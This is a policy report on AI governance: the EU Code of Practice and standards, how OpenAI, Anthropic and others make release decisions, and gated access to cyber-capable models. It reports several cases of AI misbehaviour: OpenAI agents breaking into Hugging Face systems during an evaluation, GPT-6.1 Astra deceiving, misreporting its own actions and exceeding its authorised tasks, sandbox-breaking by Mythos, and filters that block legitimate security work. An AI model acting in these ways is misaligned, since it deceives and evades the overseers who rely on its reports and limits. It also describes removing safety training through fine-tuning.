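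Nearly a thousand participants could comment on successive drafts, although civil society groups complained that large developers had privileged access. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but less than ten months after drafting began. By comparison, the first harmonised standard took almost three and a half years from request to citation.

The drafters of the Code could move faster partly because they didn't need a vote by national standards institutes. The chairs decided how to use the comments, and the Commission and the member states then judged whether the result was adequate. This gave a few experts, whose identities were public, more influence over the text than any individual has in JTC 21.

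The safety and security chapter is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. A company that signs it commits to writing a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks. Before releasing a model, it must then examine at least four kinds of risk:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
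- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company tests the model and compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance. It should release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases it must also have independent outside evaluators examine the model. It normally gives the AI Office a report on the model, including its reasons for releasing it, by the time the model reaches the EU market.

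If a developer's tests showed that its new model could find and exploit weaknesses in common software, the Code would require the developer to assess the risk of cyberattacks specifically, explain to the AI Office why that risk was acceptable and describe its safeguards. This process is stricter than the one in ISO/IEC 42001, but the developer still chooses the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

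Commitment 8 of the Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility inside the company for four tasks: overseeing the management of systemic risks, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is effective. Signatories must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The EU's GPAI Code of Practice is voluntary, but its readers are already starting to treat it like law. The wording of one of its commitments is open enough that the European Commission's digital department published a report on it in October 2026. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, by the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also includes a checklist for companies.

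By early August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Companies that refuse to sign all or part of the code of practice must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the rules.

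Signing the Code brings a weaker legal benefit than following a harmonised standard, because a signatory can use the Code as evidence of compliance but gets no presumption of conformity. The Commission could raise the Code's status by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give it "general validity" across the EU. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). She also asked how the Commission had decided whether to adopt an implementing act, which the complainant had suggested.

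### Private authors, public law

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that hold the copyright in their standards and earn money from them. This arrangement is harder to defend now that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats harmonised standards as part of the law.

The first important case, *James Elliott Construction*, began with a dispute between an Irish building contractor and its supplier of stone. In 2016 the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it. The Court based this partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text.

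The second case began when two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in consumer products. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies. On 5 March 2024, the Court ruled against the Commission. It reasoned that people need to be able to read the law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

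The ruling concerned requests to the Commission under the EU's rules on access to documents, and it did not oblige CEN and CENELEC to give away their standards. The 2025 request to JTC 21 acknowledges that people may ask for the AI standards in this way. Drafts are still sold. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 while the public could still comment on it.

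Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, wants public access to cover the drafting of standards as well as the finished texts. It complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that if standards are part of EU law, the public should be able to see the minutes and working documents of JTC 21 and know whom its experts work for. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

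The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect and so isn't part of EU law. On this view, the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or agendas, and the Commission must withhold them if disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it didn't hold documents showing the experts' employers.

The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, takes a more cautious view of the ruling. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, agreed that the Court had dealt with finished standards but pointed out that it had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants, so the Commission was treating an open question as settled. In November, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that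 she had asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards.

Some critics go beyond access to documents and object that private bodies should not write rules with public force at all. Defenders of the system reply that the standards are voluntary and that the Commission decides which ones get legal effect.

The standards are voluntary in the sense that a company can always comply in another way, but for some products that choice affects who can assess compliance. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of recruitment software can check its own compliance whether or not it follows a harmonised standard. The provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as face recognition, can do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it has to pay an outside body to assess the system.

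The Commission has real control over which standards get legal effect, as its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 shows. It also chooses what the standards cover, comments throughout the drafting and can refuse to cite the finished standard. But it told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal and procedural requirements. If several designs for a bias test would satisfy the Act, JTC 21 chooses between them.

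The Commission also finds it harder to refuse a standard that is late and that companies are waiting for. It could more easily refuse if it had common specifications ready, but in February 2026 it wasn't planning to write any. It attends the drafting meetings, whose minutes aren't public, and this reduces the risk that it will have to choose between a poor standard and none.

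## Who inside a company decides whether a model is released?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff review the evidence on a new model, and the chief executive makes or shares the final decision. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to assign responsibility for severe risks, but each company chooses who holds it. Outsiders learn about that choice mainly from the company's safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI.

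### From test results to a decision

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In practice, that means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who therefore depend on the people they advise.

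OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, neither of which forbids release. Once a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At "Critical", it must also have such safeguards during development.

At Anthropic, two people decide together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, sets out the procedure:

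1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report.
2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release.
4. They send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

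The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

The board and the Trust normally just receive the decision, but they must approve the report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Suppose Anthropic found that its new model could help a skilled team make a biological weapon, while a rival already sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic could argue that its own release would add little to the total danger. Amodei and the officer couldn't by themselves approve a report that relied heavily on this argument.

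Even then, the directors and trustees would be approving a report, not a particular release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and can release models in between. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant release decisions, and the company publishes extra analysis if a model is significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches certain capability levels needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before release. The February 2025 version named three councils that might review the company's response to a worrying test result but didn't list their members.

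Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the company would release a model of moderate risk, hold back one of high risk and stop developing one of critical risk. Unnamed "senior-level decision-makers" reviewed the evidence that determined the risk level, and no single test was decisive.

xAI used numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests and to lie in fewer than half of the trials on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. An outsider could check these limits more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but a model that lied in 49% of the trials would pass. xAI also planned to give each risk an "owner" on its staff.

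In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines", at which developers should strengthen controls, and "red lines", at which they should stop work. The framework is clearer about when a developer should hold a model back than about who would make that decision.

| Developer | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule | What it publishes |
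|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, including its safety committee | System cards |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; in marginal-risk cases, the board and the Trust must approve | System cards, redacted Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal safety teams and councils | A corporate governance body | Not specified | Model cards, safety reports |
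| Meta (2025) | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | Not specified | Model cards |
| xAI (2025) | Staff, with an owner for each risk | Not specified | Not specified | Model cards |

All five developers test their own models, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. If a company's framework gives nobody the power to overrule a release, ordinary company law applies and the board can replace the executives. That is a weak check at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, where the two founders together hold a majority.

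### Boards, trustees and attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, so state governments have a say in how it is run. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and OpenAI made commitments to both attorneys general in return for their agreement to the change.

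Several of the undertakings concern releases. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand further safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

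These powers are strong on paper, and no other developer in the table has made comparable promises to state officials. Their weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members at the time of the restructuring. A director who had approved a business plan on one board might have to stop the plan's main product on the other. OpenAI promised that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not also sit on the board of the business.

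Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of share and is run by five trustees with no financial stake in the company, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes. The share lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace the directors they elected, and the board can dismiss him.

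The Trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so if the directors had split along those lines over a release, he would have had the deciding vote on his own decision.

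Later that month, Anthropic filed plans to sell shares to the public. The Trust would still elect most directors, but the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on other general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both directors.

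The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thought the trustees looked more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety body. The Trust does have some safety powers. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

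### What California and New York require in writing

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house
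- which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow these processes
- how the company manages risks from its own use of its models
- when and how it will update the framework

The law lets each company choose who decides. A company could comply with a framework under which the chief executive makes every release decision after hearing from the safety team. It doesn't need an independent committee or a safety officer with a veto. But if the company promises a veto in its framework, it must honour that promise, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

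Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that this "frontier compliance framework" is weaker and places no binding limits on internal use. Anthropic keeps the two separate so that the policy can focus on the gravest risks instead of covering every legal obligation. That is a sensible aim, but it means that readers of the better-known policy can't assume California will enforce what it says.

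New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. New York will therefore also require large developers to describe their internal governance, and will leave them about as free to design it as SB 53 does.

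### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rules for a model at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level in cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts.

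Under the framework, a model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence the company gathered over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September.

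In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. In a test of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, so OpenAI also used separate programs to detect misuse.

Another set of tests imitated an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, whereas Astra never did. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but kept the strongest cyber functions for a smaller group. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed.

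Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its safeguards and restricted access. But it released the model only 27 days after the first warning and two days after the formal designation. The framework leaves OpenAI's managers to judge the main question, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company published test scores to support its answer, but it hadn't set a pass mark that outsiders could compare the scores with.

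*Path to Astra* also doesn't name the person or committee that approved the release. If OpenAI followed its framework, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and Altman or a delegate decided. A reader can't tell from the announcement whether the group recommended release without conditions, whether anyone dissented or whether the board's safety committee reviewed the decision.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

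OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

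Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the earlier version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the newspaper didn't identify the evaluations.

These reports quote only Jain on the reasons, and none of them identifies who made the decision. It may have followed the formal route, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and Altman accepted the recommendation. Managers could also have withdrawn the model before the group had anything to decide. The difference matters for judging whether the advisers can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. If Altman did not want to release the model, this case is not evidence that they can.

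The stated reasons concern the model's behavior, and a capability threshold wouldn't have caught this problem by itself, since a model can become less reliable without becoming more capable. OpenAI treated alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) as part of the safeguards for the original Astra, so it could have applied the same standard to the successor. The original had respected its limits unusually well, which made its record hard for the successor to match.

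OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and its annual developers' conference was a day away when it held the model back. But it had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and had more on the way, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Having other models to offer probably made this one easier to shelve. Jain also described the bar as "extremely high" for models that OpenAI ships to users. Companies decide separately, and usually less publicly, whether employees may keep using a model that misses this bar.

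### How a developer can change its own rules

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it. The best-known example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The first version, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.0 kept a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 dropped this unconditional pledge.

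Anthropic replaced the pledge with two lists. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic also publishes goals for itself in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but describes them as "not hard commitments".

An appendix still contains promises to delay development and release as needed, but only in two situations:

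- Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their protections.

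Anthropic's current policy replaces a fixed rule from its 2023 policy with a decision that more people have to approve. Suppose Anthropic had a highly capable model without adequate safeguards and believed that a careless rival was three months behind. The 2023 policy would have required it to pause. Under the current one, neither promise would clearly apply, since the rival would soon have such a model and couldn't show that it was safe, so Anthropic could go ahead. But if it justified this by pointing to the rival, it would have to explain the reasoning in its Risk Report and get approval from the board and the Trust.

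Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers together. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, because nobody yet knew which safeguards those models would need.

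Calvin argued that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments" to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't show that the risk is under control. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made, including its support for SB 53, its strict filtering of biological questions and its delay of Mythos, one of its models. Mowshowitz accepted that these were sacrifices, though he thought circumstances had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

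The argument about competition is strong, since a pause by one company doesn't remove a danger that its rivals also create. But Anthropic no longer promises to stop when it is in a close race against less careful rivals, which is also when commercial pressure is greatest and an outside constraint would be most useful. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and a company that wants to release a model will find it easy to believe that a rival is close behind.

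Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In November 2026 the company used that freedom to postpone the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei attributed the delay to higher internal standards for safety and security and said that no incident had prompted it. The company can therefore still slow down without a pledge, but it can also end such a delay whenever it likes.

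Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whose consent isn't required. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, along with a record of the differences. By July 2026 it had issued four further versions, two of which changed how it defines the threshold for automated AI research.

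Some changes correct rules that worked badly. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush, according to its online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Other changes are harder to judge from outside. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, the company narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that theft by insiders contributed little to the dangers these protections were meant to address. Even if that is right, the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company made the change because its analysis had improved or because the change was convenient.

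OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders usually see the evidence a company chooses to publish and the final decision, but not the discussion in between. OpenAI didn't publish a Safety Advisory Group recommendation with its announcements about Astra. Anthropic's trust agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't check how shareholders might change or dissolve the Trust.

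A decision from November 2026 shows how much can stay hidden even at a company that publishes long reports. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if AI is plausibly a major cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. On 10 November, the company disclosed in an amendment to its share-sale documents that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

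The two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about a trend. Anthropic also has a good reason to act on forecasts, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research that caused it has already happened. But the public can't examine the forecasts. METR, which reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

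The August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated that the private figures implied 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. With numbers this close, the outcome depends on judgements that readers of the public report cannot check.

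The result matters in practice because the policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and its promises to delay are also tied to such models. The policy doesn't make clear whether these rules apply when the company as a whole has met the threshold but no current model has. Anthropic said in its filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

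Employees can see more than the public. Anthropic must share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of them. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint can go to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If it concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one director must receive it. SB 53 also legally protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks or violations of the law. These employees may be the only people able to compare the published reasons for a release with what the company knew when it decided.

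## How is access restricted when a model is only partly released?

A developer that releases only part of a model has to decide what to hold back, from whom and for how long. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, before releasing them to everyone. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reserving their models' strongest hacking functions for users they had approved.

### GPT-2 and the limits of delay

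OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and phishing messages. During the delay, it gave a few research groups early access to larger versions to study how convincing the text was and how extremists might use it.

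In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI presented the release as a test case for developers of stronger models.

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and complained that they couldn't check its results without the model. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's delay had kept a model of this size from the public for only about six months.

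The lack of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Unlike GPT-2, the models in the 2026 programmes stay on company servers, where the developer can still refuse a request or close an account.

### What each part of a gate can stop

Gated access combines several checks, each with its own weakness.

| Part of the gate | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
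|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Anonymous users, or banned users who return under another name | An approved person with bad intentions, or a thief with that person's login |
| Vetting of the purpose | Applicants with no legitimate need | An approved user who later does something else |
| Different safeguards for different users | Dangerous requests from the general public | Harmful requests that look harmless |
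| Usage monitoring | Repeated or obvious misuse | Misuse that resembles normal work |
| Revocation | Further use | Harm already done with what the user obtained |

Suppose a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses) at an approved firm uses the model to break into a company that hasn't hired her. She passes the identity check, and her firm's stated purpose is genuine. The model's safeguards may not stop her either, because the request looks like her usual work. Monitoring will catch her only if a person or program can tell that this target isn't in her contract. The developer can then close her account, but she keeps any attack code she has saved.

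Monitoring also requires records, which many companies don't want a supplier to keep. Anthropic stores data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers are exempt, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine after an incident.

A user may also be able to weaken a model's safeguards or copy the model without stealing its weights. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through its developer's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further. A user may also copy a gated model through distillation, which means training a new model on its outputs. The developer can watch for both and cut off the user, but its access restrictions won't apply to a copy that already works.

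### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and had no plans to make it generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used this flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

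Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

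Anthropic chose the participants. Many other organisations spent the next two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company had worked with the US government, existing partners, the security industry and open-source maintainers before the expansion. An attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

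### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A week later, Anthropic began offering one model under two names. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The US government temporarily suspended access to both, but Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later versions.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that separate programs called classifiers screen each request to Fable, the public version. If they detect high-risk hacking work or most kinds of biology research, an older Claude model answers instead of Fable.

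Diverting a request is less abrupt than refusing it, but it also affects people with good reasons to ask. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company deliberately made Fable 5's filters cautious at launch and accepted that they would divert some legitimate security work.

In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards just as robust. If that is right, more than half of the predecessor's blocks were unnecessary. An outsider couldn't check this without knowing which harmful requests now get through.

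Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. Claude Security scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed, and this narrow purpose in effect replaces some of the checks on the user.

### Daybreak and the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders and covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red gives access to models specially trained to find flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

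OpenAI screens the public's requests with programs that run outside the model. It removes these programs for users in the Blue tier, but the model they use is still trained to refuse some requests. For the Red tier, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse fewer requests.

OpenAI tested this with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them and the same model in Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, so removing the outer filter made almost no difference. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. The test didn't cover the everyday defensive work that Blue mainly supports.

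OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with its strongest cyber functions held back. Astra now also has a Red version, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gave to selected Red customers on 5 November and planned to extend to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" in cybersecurity. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks.

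Checks on users can't stop the model itself from attacking the wrong target while an honest user is doing authorised work, so OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that users set. When OpenAI tested it without the usual safety instructions, the model exceeded those limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is a large improvement if it also holds outside OpenAI's own tests.

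### Unauthorised access to Mythos

On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users were accessing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited the case in a letter to President Trump. The group called gates before release "necessary but insufficient" and argued that developers should have to report serious incidents whether or not they have released the model.

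The access restrictions had failed in their basic purpose of keeping out people Anthropic hadn't approved. They may still have been worthwhile, because a leak to some users exposes a model to fewer people than a public launch does, and the developer can still close those users' accounts.

Since then, Anthropic has tightened and published its security rules. In June it made the new Glasswing members meet its security requirements before getting access. The rules for its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October, are more specific. Teams that use the model for attack-style testing need phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

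Anthropic's documents on these rules don't link them to the April incident. The rules would make a stolen password or an old access key less useful to an outsider, but they wouldn't stop an approved employee from misusing a valid login. Anthropic also asks organisations to attest that they have these controls, so access depends partly on self-reporting.

### Which admission criteria are public

For Project Glasswing, Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted but did not publish detailed admission criteria. The support page *Cyber Verification Program* now gives much more detail and divides users into three tiers.

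| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

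An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one recognised proof of competence, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been in business for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document its services and recent work. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

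A firm can judge its chances from these rules, but they favour established companies. A new company has to wait a year or earn one of the listed proofs, and an independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however skilled. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

The top tier has the fewest fixed criteria. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government, and the applicant must show what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, so choices Anthropic made before publishing any detailed criteria still affect who has the most access.

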